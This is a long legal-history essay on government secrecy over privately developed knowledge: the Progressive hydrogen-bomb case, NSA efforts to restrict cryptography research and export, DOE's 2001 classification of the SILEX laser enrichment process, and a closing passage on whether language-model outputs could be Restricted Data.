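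Bethe replied that each item revealed little by itself and that a reader would have to be "very astute" to connect them. He pointed to France, which had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, but by his count took ten years to get from its first atomic test to a thermonuclear one. He worried most about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the main idea on their own. He compared the earlier disclosures to a slow leak and the article to a blow-out. Kidder answered that the French delay could have had many causes. He said a newcomer would also need a series of nuclear tests, which might bring sanctions, and that this was a far bigger obstacle than missing one idea. Bethe granted that a hydrogen bomb took a lot more than the idea, but he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line of defense for as long as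 possible.

In his last letter, an undated note, Bethe still disagreed about the French but told Kidder that "on exhibits 3 and 5, you are right". According to Morland, Kidder thought this conceded the whole case. Bethe probably conceded less, since Kidder's preceding letter had made only two narrow points about those exhibits: that the drawings in an encyclopedia article were classified under the government's own guide, and that one of the magazine reports cited the Soviet physicist's published paper. Still, the note is hard to reconcile with Bethe's sworn statement that the public literature did not reveal the concepts.

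Kidder also complained, echoing Norris Bradbury's warning of 1946, that no outsider could know whether Morland's guesses were right until the government sued. One of the government's experts then swore in a public affidavit that the article described the basic design concepts of American weapons. Kidder thought this overstated what Morland had found, but anyone could now conclude from the affidavit that a man with little scientific training had discovered the secret. Bethe agreed that the publicity gave other countries an incentive to look, but asked what else the government should have done. He argued that if it could never object for fear of drawing attention, anyone could publish any major military secret.

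DeVolpi and colleagues were so troubled by the affidavits that they wrote to Senator John Glenn, chair of a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to report a government security breach. Glenn's committee eventually sent the letter to DOE for comment, and DOE classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it anyway.

### Secret reports on open shelves

Much of the argument took place in secret. Warren issued a protective order on 14 March to keep sensitive filings from the public, and two of the Argonne scientists needed security clearances to help the defence. On 12 June he held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the injunction. The defence had found better evidence, two government reports on hydrogen bomb design that had been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. The government admitted that one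 of them revealed all three of the concepts it called the essential secret.

The reports were there because of a mass declassification programme. Between 1971 and 1976 officials declassified nearly 1.5 million documents. They made mistakes because they took short cuts to save time, according to GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979), a study by Congress's auditors. Another GAO report, *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), found that about 6 percent of the documents in one group that officials rechecked should have stayed secret.

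Three days after the hearing, Warren refused to lift the injunction. His second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) begins with what counts as the public domain. He relied on a 1975 appeals court ruling that classified information is not public until it has been the subject of an "official disclosure", because readers discount rumours but believe officials. He then held that an accidental declassification did not count, and that an earlier release does not bind the government if it later decides that further release would endanger national security. Staff had taken the reports off the shelves as soon as they found the error. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them.

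These two steps are hard to reconcile. If official documents matter because readers trust them, the Los Alamos reports, which had been publicly available for years, were far more useful to a foreign government than a journalist's article. Warren's approach protects the government's legal power to treat a fact as secret, but it doesn't show that the injunction kept the fact from anyone.

The defence had also collected articles that appeared during the case, including some in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine. Warren found them too speculative to matter. One touched on the third concept, but only as something the weapon's inventors "may have" done. He saw a marked difference between mentioning many possibly relevant ideas and specifying the three that were relevant. Under this test, a partial or hesitant account in the press does not lift the restriction on publishing a complete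 and confident one.

### Hansen's letter and the government's withdrawal

The appeal moved slowly, partly because of the magazine's choices. It had proposed an 89-day schedule for written arguments and did not seriously ask for a faster hearing until 15 June. For that reason, the U.S. Supreme Court (1979) refused on 2 July to order the appeals court to speed up the case. A dissenting justice thought courts should review any order against publication without unnecessary delay.

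Opinion in the press had meanwhile turned against the government. On 11 March the *New York Times* had called a week or two of restraint tolerable, but two weeks later it wrote that the government had failed to prove its case. In May the American Society of Newspaper Editors voted to join the appeal. When three judges in Chicago heard the case in mid-September, the government argued for the first time that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, but the judges never ruled on that argument.

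A letter by Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, ended the case. As a hobby, Hansen had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The winner would be the first entry that DOE classified. He put together his own design without having seen Morland's article and included it in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He also asked in the letter why the government had not prosecuted certain prominent scientists and officials who, he said, had given away real secrets. DOE classified the letter and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*. The order did not cover other newspapers, and the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September.

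The Justice Department gave up the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the department would ask the courts to lift the orders against *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian*, while its criminal division looked into possible prosecutions. Knoll put the magazine's legal costs up to then at $150,000. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, about six months later than planned.

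The magazine wanted a ruling even after it had won the right to publish. According to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the government asked the court to declare the case moot, meaning nothing remained to decide, and to keep some filings secret permanently. The magazine opposed both requests. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is one word, "dismissed", dated 1 October. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone, and the two sides agreed on what to do with the sealed papers. DeVolpi and colleagues later gave the unclassified part of the closed court file to the University of Chicago's libraries.

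### What the case settled

The case produced only a preliminary injunction, which has since been vacated. In granting it, Warren, a trial judge, decided only that the government was likely to win. There was no trial, and no higher court approved or rejected his reasoning. Trial court decisions do not bind other judges, so a judge with a similar case today could follow Warren or ignore him. Lawyers will certainly cite his opinion, since there is nothing else to cite. But Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc*, goes too far in writing that it "continues to provide precedent" for later classification decisions, unless that means only that lawyers can still cite it.

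The government avoided a defeat. DeVolpi and colleagues think Hansen's letter let it abandon the case with the born-secret reading intact, and they suspect that officials had welcomed the case as a chance to put the classification system on a firmer legal footing. That suspicion is speculative, but it fits Schlesinger's remark that the precedent alone would have been reason enough to sue.

Historians have been more interested in the people who broke the secrecy. Wellerstein's book gives a chapter to Morland, Hansen and another researcher, William Arkin, who all defied or got round secrecy controls. According to a review in Secrecy News (2021), Wellerstein seems to think such efforts mattered more than official attempts at reform. The reviewer disagreed, and considered Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's openness programme of the 1990s the sharpest break in nuclear secrecy since 1945.

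Warren could find no plausible reason why the public needed technical details about the bomb for an informed debate, a conclusion that deserves more doubt than it has received. DeVolpi and colleagues offer a counterexample from Alexander DeVolpi's own work. In the late 1970s the United States based much of its nuclear energy policy on the claim that nobody could make reactor plutonium unusable in weapons, and it kept the supporting data secret. DeVolpi wrote a book against the claim from unclassified sources, and on a literal reading of the Act the whole book was Restricted Data. He may have been wrong about plutonium, as the energy analyst Amory Lovins argued, but Lovins also had to work out facts about weapons from public sources to make that argument.

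## Cryptography research and secrecy orders, 1977 to 1999

Congress never passed a born-secret law for cryptography, so in the 1970s officials who wanted to keep a private cryptographer's idea secret had to use other laws. The National Security Agency (NSA) relied mainly on the export rules for weapons and a statute on patent applications.

The agency had rarely needed either for private research, because few people outside government worked on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a second, private key can read it. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the NSA accepted that the two men had used no classified material but still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman]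 technique as classified." The agency was treating their work as born secret, although no statute made it so.

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that publishing such work might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which required a State Department licence to export cryptographic equipment or technical data about it. He also mentioned the laws on atomic secrets and classified information. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

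Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, told Hellman that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act stopped him from publishing. He said the export law might apply if a court treated a public talk as an "export", but such a prosecution might well fail under the First Amendment. Schwartz advised against letting Hellman's two graduate students present their own papers, since the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. The students stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

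In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional to the extent that they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The office thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it came with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The closest precedent it could find was the Atomic Energy Act, which was still untested.

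The department did not publish this opinion. Researchers learned of it only in 1980, through the hearings behind the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Until then, cryptographers had worried for almost two years about a rule that the Justice Department considered unconstitutional.

### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor with no government ties to keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. President Carter's 1978 order on ordinary classification barred officials from classifying private research that used no secret information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The order expressly left the Act unchanged.

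Patent applications are a sensible place to look for secrets because they must explain how an invention works. A Navy lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's anti-fouling paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time. But the patent application, he said, was a book that "tells the complete story".

Patent Office staff with security clearances screen every application against lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. If the government has no property interest in the invention, and the Commissioner of Patents thinks disclosure might harm national security, the office shows the application to the interested agencies. If the head of one of these agencies concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. In fiscal year 1979 the office received 107,409 applications,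 showed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings.

A secrecy order withholds the patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. Violations carry up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Abandoning the application does not lift the order. Each order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely, and during a declared national emergency it continues without review. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept orders in force this way until March 1979. An applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Patent Office records showed only three appeals between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the office rescinded the order before the Secretary ruled.

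The Act also provides for "just compensation" for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. The inventor can claim once the Patent Office confirms that it would otherwise grant the patent, and can sue if the agency's offer is too low. The House Committee on Government Operations called this right "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. Its agencies held that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only potential buyer and did not use the invention. Inventors with a commercial market could hardly prove what customers would have paid for something they were forbidden to describe.

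The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports Patent Office figures showing 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number at about 50 new orders a year, which was roughly right in 2020 but is now much too low.

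Most secrecy orders cover inventions in which the government has a stake. Officials call the rest "John Doe" orders. These made up 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, with 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. The published figures do not show how many of the 6,471 orders in force bind private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists called John Doe orders "a constitutional anomaly" in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007) and noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court.

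### The Davida and Nicolai orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computer data. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977, and on 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested and that gave no reason. He first heard about it by telephone, while several students waiting in his office listened. The order required him to name everyone who had received his technical report, but the department's secretary might have sent copies to anyone who asked.

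The university's chancellor protested, newspapers picked up the story, and the Patent Office rescinded the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA in the summer of 1977, said the order was a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already in the open literature. He added that if Davida had published in academic journals, there would have been no question of a secrecy order. Inman meant this as a defence of the NSA, but it also exposes a weakness of the Act, which does not restrain an inventor who publishes without filing an application.

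A National Science Foundation (NSF) grant had supported Davida's work, so it was not entirely private. The House committee argued that when one agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request a secrecy order. Under that reading, only the NSF could have requested the order on Davida's invention.

The second case involved no such grant. Carl Nicolai and two co-inventors had applied for a patent on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Inman had by then referred such decisions to senior NSA staff, who disagreed about this one. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the agency's account of the dispute. The research directorate and the staff who protected American communications saw no reason for secrecy. One official pointed out that so many similar systems were already public that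 it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate still wanted a secrecy order, and Inman sided with it, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978. This reversal is more telling than Davida's because Inman, the NSA's director, had made the original decision himself, knowing his experts' objections. He later remarked that the publicity had greatly improved the scrambler's sales prospects. The NSA then required approval from a board of its most senior employees before requesting any order on a patent application. By 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

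### Inman's case for a new law

In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director. The magazine reported that he wanted authority like the Atomic Energy Commission's power over private nuclear research. In a speech the following January, he argued in more detail that published research might prompt foreign governments to replace codes the NSA could read, and that outside researchers might discover the principles behind American code machines. Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an appendix to a National Academies report, explained that the second danger would last a long time because some American encoding equipment still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030.

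Inman's proposal was much milder than the born-secret doctrine. It would have restricted only a "central core" of critical information. The government would bear the burden of proof and need approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could hear secret evidence. It would also compensate anyone who lost money. Inman could not publicly give examples of the harm he feared, so his audience had to take his central claim on trust.

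Corrigan-Gibbs concludes from NSA documents and Hellman's memory that Inman first tried to have a law drafted along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act. The internal NSA history calls his proposed bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free American business from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to loosen Pentagon control generally. No such bill seems to have reached Congress, and it is unclear whether anyone drafted a full one. In December 1980 the House committee reported that it had found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified.

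### Voluntary review, 1981

Inman turned to persuasion instead. After the Davida affair, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida, and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. None of the outside members sought a security clearance for the work. Schwartz asked them to accept provisionally and on faith that publishing cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May 1980 the group voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint.

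An early draft of the scheme would have let a committee with security clearances advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop a paper. The final scheme, adopted in 1981, was voluntary. The NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would promptly suggest any changes, deletions or delays, with reasons "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still ignore the advice after that.

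Davida alone dissented, arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge useful in real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two and resolved both with the authors. This was respectable cooperation in a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year. According to Wallerstein, the NSA was still not entirely satisfied. Officials disliked the precedent and thought it dangerous to review a paper for security while a journal was already considering it. Above all, they feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through. Voluntary review was weakest in that case, because a researcher with a breakthrough has the strongest reason to publish quickly.

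Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a single government agency that understood their work. Voluntary review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so rapidly.

The government had more control over research it funded. In 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA public-key system, that it would not fund part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund that part. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency would classify his results. The NSF eventually funded him on condition that he report any potentially classifiable results and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same terms for his colleague Ronald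 Rivest and negotiated different ones.

### Export rules and source code

In the 1990s the export rules did far more than secrecy orders to restrict cryptography. American companies could not freely sell strong encryption abroad, and many did not want to maintain a separate, stronger version for customers at home, so the rules weakened domestic products too. Individual programmers were harder to control. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread overseas over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

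Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had written, including its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. After the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, she struck down those rules too, but only as they applied to Bernstein.

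On 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld her decision by two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The Justice Department had called for precise guidelines and safeguards in 1978, and Inman had offered judicial review in 1979. A narrower law with these protections might have fared better in court.

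In September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which has no force as precedent. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and the case went back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had brought a similar suit because he wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He lost in 1998 before a trial judge who regarded source code as mainly a functional device. In April 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes a computer do things, the court allowed the government more room to regulate code than a political pamphlet. It left open whether national security could justify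 the export rules and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version.

*Junger* is still good law, but it protects less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. It did not strike down any export control, and the appeals court that did strike one down later withdrew its opinion.

### Why control failed

Commercial demand probably did more than the courts to loosen the export rules on encryption. Inman recalled that in the 1970s the only buyers of encryption apart from governments were drug dealers, and that he was puzzled by academics' interest in it. He went to California to ask, and learned that they expected businesses to need protection for their computers. By the 1990s banks and online shops did need it, and American software companies were complaining that they were losing sales to foreign rivals because of the export rules. The lawsuits added pressure, but the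 government relaxed the rules before any appeals court had issued a final ruling against it.

Foreign researchers made secrecy in the United States less useful. From 1992 PGP relied on a cipher developed in Zurich, and in 2000 the US government chose a design by two Belgians as its new encryption standard. Hellman had argued in 1980 that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment, and that even they were catching up.

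Cryptography is also easier to put to use than bomb physics, since it needs no plutonium. Davida told Congress that microprocessors could turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. By the time the NSA began seeking new powers, the ideas were widely available. When *Scientific American* described the RSA system in August 1977, the system's inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

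The NSA still had some influence without controlling publication. While IBM was designing the government's data encryption standard in the 1970s, the agency tried to cut the key length from 64 bits to 48, which would have made messages much easier to crack, and the two settled on 56.

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was less than he had feared, because foreign users adopted the new methods slowly. Looking back after the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said he would instead have asked how quickly the academics' systems could be ready to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's.

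## A private uranium enrichment process made secret: SILEX

About a year and a half after the government relaxed its export rules on encryption, DOE used the Atomic Energy Act to make part of a private company's invention secret. The invention, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), was a way of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had been developing since 1992. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Most reactors need only a few percent and bombs need far more, but the same technology can often enrich uranium for either use.

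### The decision of June 2001

On 26 June 2001, DOE announced in a brief notice in the *Federal Register* (2001), the government's official journal, that the Secretary of Energy had classified as Restricted Data "certain privately generated information" about the process. The notice named Silex and USEC, an American enrichment company that had bought the rights to evaluate and develop SILEX in 1996. DOE did not identify the classified parts or give its reasons, but the wording implies that the rest of the process stayed unclassified.

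Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists gave a fuller account the same day in Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). Officials told him they wanted to keep the details secret because SILEX could help someone enrich uranium for weapons as well as power stations. One called the procedure "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the result.

SILEX's owners had probably expected the classification. In October 1999 the American and Australian governments exchanged notes providing that their new agreement on SILEX would cover any information Australia had already sent to the United States that the two governments "subsequently determined" was Restricted Data. That wording implies that secrecy depends on a later decision, but under a literal reading of the Act, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists.

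USEC belonged to the US government until its privatisation in 1998, so for about two years a state-owned company was paying for research on SILEX. DOE nevertheless treated the information as privately generated.

### Whether SILEX was the first case

In 2001 Aftergood called SILEX the first use of the Act against privately held information "in over twenty years". Ten years later, on the website of his organisation, FAS, he called it the first and only such use. He withdrew that claim within days, after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of DOE's Office of Classification, told him of at least one other case. That case involved a technology similar to AVLIS, another laser enrichment method. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that in the early 1970s officials had also considered some of KMS Fusion's technology to be classified. KMS was a private company working on laser fusion, which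 shares some physics with the hydrogen bomb.

Both men were speaking from memory, and the correction on the FAS site cites no classification order for either case. SILEX is therefore the first case with a public notice, which DOE has required only since the late 1990s. It also seems to be the latest. FAS still gave 2001 as the most recent date when it discussed Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

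Officials had been looking for private enrichment processes long before SILEX. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to tell the agency whenever they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. Weston-Dawkes described a long history of officials approaching private researchers whose work they thought needed review.

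The four companies that gave up their centrifuge research in the 1960s fared worse than Silex, because the Commission asked them to stop altogether, while DOE let Silex and USEC continue in secret. But when a company agrees to an informal request, there is no formal decision to count or challenge, so the short list of known cases is not a reliable measure of how often the government has controlled private nuclear work.

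Aftergood distinguished all these cases from Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked out ideas that the government already possessed and had classified, whereas SILEX was a new invention. The Act's definition covers both, but the justification is different because officials who stop a rediscovery are protecting the government's own secret, while in the SILEX case they took control of knowledge from a foreign company's laboratory.

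### How DOE decides on private information

In 2001 DOE followed an earlier version of its present classification rule, Part 1045 of the energy title of the Code of Federal Regulations. That version, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), already let only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary make such decisions and required a public notice.

Under the present rule, the process starts with the review that authors must get from DOE before they release anything that might contain Restricted Data. Corporations are covered too, so an AI company would on paper face the same procedure. Until the review, the author must mark the document as a working paper and protect it at the highest level of secrecy it might turn out to need. If the author does not plan to release it, a specially trained classification officer must review it instead. A government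 contractor may well have such an officer on its staff, but a start-up with no government ties will not. (Its safest first step is probably a letter describing the subject in general terms. DOE accepts written questions about its procedures and tries to answer within 60 days.)

DOE then judges whether release would pose undue risk, starting from its list of presumptions. General descriptions of an enrichment process and the theory behind it are normally open, while details of the critical steps or components are normally secret. The SILEX decision fits this division because it covered only "certain elements" of the process.

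Officials then apply seven criteria. Besides public knowledge, weapons risks and public benefit, they consider whether publication would help an enemy develop countermeasures to American weapons, damage foreign relations, or make a government programme cheaper or more acceptable to the public. A possible contribution to economic growth favours release. They may not classify information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

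If another agency sends in a document that no existing guidance covers, the director of the Office of Classification has 90 days to decide, and the agency must protect the document as at least Secret in the meantime. The rule sets no such deadline for the Secretary when the information is private, so a company could wait a long time without knowing whether it may publish or sell its own work.

After DOE decides to classify information, it must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*. The notice need not contain any details, and it must protect both national security and the interests of the private party. The provision doesn't require DOE to write to the owner. An owner who submitted the information will presumably hear from DOE, but one whose work reached DOE some other way might have to recognise it from a deliberately vague notice.

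An owner can object in two ways. Anyone with access to Restricted Data can bring a formal challenge, which the agency concerned must answer within 60 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, or does not arrive within 180 days, the challenger can appeal to the director of the Office of Classification and then to the director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. Both directors are the Secretary's subordinates, so the owner would be asking them to overrule their superior. Someone without access can propose declassification in writing, but the rule sets no deadline for DOE to answer. An interagency panel hears appeals about other classified information, but Restricted Data has no equivalent, so an owner who wanted an outside review would have to go to court.

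### The expiry clause DOE withdrew in 2026

In July 2026 the online Code of Federal Regulations marked Part 1045 as recently changed. But its table of contents for 13 July lists no new section, and the introductory part of the rule, as of 6 August, shows no amendment after 2023. The mark probably came from the five-year expiry clause that DOE had published in May.

DOE withdrew that clause on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, because of adverse comments, according to the law firm Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). One commenter had objected that regulations could lapse automatically even if DOE never held the promised public consultations. DOE had also published an identical proposal on the same day it published the clause, and that proposal was still pending, with no timetable, when Foley wrote. The procedure for private information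 is therefore unchanged for now.

The Department of Energy had planned the same five-year limit for its access permit rule, which matters more to a company like Silex. If that rule lapsed while the Act stayed in force, private companies would still need authority to handle Restricted Data but would lose the usual procedure for getting it.

### Doing business with a secret process

An access permit lets a private company without a government contract use Restricted Data in its own business. Enrichment has long been a special case under these permits, and an old Atomic Energy Commission regulation put isotope separation in its own category and sent applications to the Commission's office in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The company's staff still need security clearances, and the company must keep the Restricted Data at an approved site. Before approving a site, officials also look at whether a foreign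 owner could control the company or obtain its information.

SILEX had an Australian owner from the beginning, and developing it might require Americans to send Restricted Data to Australia. The two countries' 1979 nuclear cooperation treaty did not allow such transfers without an amendment or a separate agreement, as Bill Clinton (1999) explained in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer Agreement*. The two governments therefore negotiated an agreement covering only SILEX and signed it in October 1999, more than a year and a half before DOE classified any of the technology.

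The *Agreement for Cooperation Between Australia and the United States of America* (1999) allows only people who have passed a background investigation and hold a clearance to see Restricted Data. Each side must control entry to the places where it keeps this data and build barriers around them where necessary. Paper documents travel in double sealed envelopes, and electronic ones must be encrypted. If either side loses anything secret, it must tell the other at once and investigate.

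The agreement also limits work in Australia to research and development, and nobody may build a SILEX enrichment plant there unless the governments amend it. Clinton told Congress that the United States would treat such an amendment as a new agreement, which Congress would have to review. Neither country may pass on the other's secrets to a third country without permission. Low-enriched uranium from an American plant can go to approved buyers, originally Canada, Egypt, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the European Atomic Energy Community. The agreement has a 30-year term and will expire around 2030 unless the governments extend it, but its main security provisions will continue for as long as either country holds the other's data or equipment.

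The agreement also restricts the United States by banning all military use of the technology and its products, so the government cannot use SILEX-enriched uranium in nuclear weapons or to fuel warships. Clinton promised that DOE would keep other enrichment technologies available for those purposes.

USEC (2003) announced in April 2003 that it would stop funding SILEX and put its money into centrifuges. In a statement reported by Nuclear Engineering International, it said that SILEX was at an early stage, faced "numerous technological hurdles" and would not be a prudent investment. The company Silex was surprised, since recent tests had gone well and it expected the process to be ready in about 2009. USEC did not cite secrecy as a reason, and it had many other reasons to leave, since it had a competing technology.

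Classification didn't deter the next partner, General Electric, either. The company took an exclusive licence in 2006, as reported in Laser Focus World's *Fuel enrichment garners GE contract* (2006), and its nuclear business with Hitachi became the majority owner of a new company, Global Laser Enrichment. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. FAS and other arms control advocates had argued against the technology because they thought it would make the spread of nuclear weapons harder to prevent. Their objection points to a limit of secrecy, since a commercial plant would show that the process works even if the details stayed classified.

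Global Laser Enrichment gave up the Wilmington licence in January 2021, when General Electric and Hitachi handed over ownership. Silex now holds 51 percent and the Canadian uranium company Cameco 49 percent, according to Silex's *Global Laser Enrichment*. Officials can evidently accommodate foreign ownership, since a company with no American owner is working in Wilmington and Sydney to develop a process that is partly American Restricted Data.

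The company now plans to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, on about 700 acres next to a former DOE enrichment plant. *GLE completes Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility license application* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that the company finished its licence application in the summer of 2025 by submitting the safety report. In March 2026 the NRC was still preparing its safety and environmental reviews and had made no decision. Twenty-five years after DOE classified parts of SILEX, the process has a test installation in Wilmington but no commercial plant.

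### Who paid

The companies seem to have paid for secrecy themselves. USEC funded research on SILEX from 1996 to 2003, before and after the classification decision, and later owners took over. Neither the *Federal Register* notice nor the 1999 agreement offers the companies money for clearances, guards or secure buildings. The agreement provides for payment only if one government exercises its right to take back material, equipment or data after a serious breach. That government must then pay the other fair market value, and the owners have no claim under that clause.

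DOE's rule for private information does not mention compensation, so an inventor is worse off in this respect than under the Invention Secrecy Act, which provides for it. An owner could still sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

Silex would have had a difficult case. It kept ownership of its invention, remained free to develop it, and sold an exclusive licence to one of the world's largest companies five years later. It would surely have kept the critical details confidential as trade secrets anyway, and classification added the threat of prison for some people who might leak them. The company also needed the government's goodwill for the agreement with Australia and, eventually, for a plant licence, so it had good reasons not to fight. An inventor who had meant to publish, or whose customers were in countries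 the agreement did not cover, would have lost much more and had a stronger claim to compensation.

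## Could a language model hold or output Restricted Data?

DOE could deal with SILEX quietly because the owners knew what they had invented and were willing to discuss it. By contrast, staff at a company that runs a language model read very few of the model's answers, and if one contained a nuclear secret, probably nobody there could recognise it. In 2025 Kylie Zhang, a graduate student at Princeton, and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist there with a law degree, examined how the Atomic Energy Act would apply to such an answer and to the model that produced it.

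Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's output may be Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They think the weights of an open-weight model may also be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. A closed model, which users reach only through the company's service, may avoid this status because the company can filter its answers. They also suggest that developers who warn the public about nuclear risks may be supplying evidence of the state of mind that the Act's main offence requires.

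No court seems to have considered any of these arguments. DOE's classification rule does not mention AI, and DOE does not appear to have issued guidance on language models or taken action against a developer over one. Little other legal writing addresses the question. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Act mainly as a precedent for new powers to classify AI research, though it agrees that Restricted Data need not come from the government or government research.

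### Unverified text and wrong designs

The Act does not define "data". The Department of Energy (DOE) glossary entry *Restricted Data* replaces the word with "all information", and DOE's rule defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge". Other definitions in the NRC's copy of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* are broad enough to cover a chatbot's answer. "Design" includes specifications, plans and drawings, the information in them, and the research data behind that information. "Research and development" includes purely theoretical analysis. None of these definitions requires anyone to have checked the material, built anything from it or understood it. The Act also says that readers should infer Congress's intent from the wording of the definitions, which favours a literal reading.

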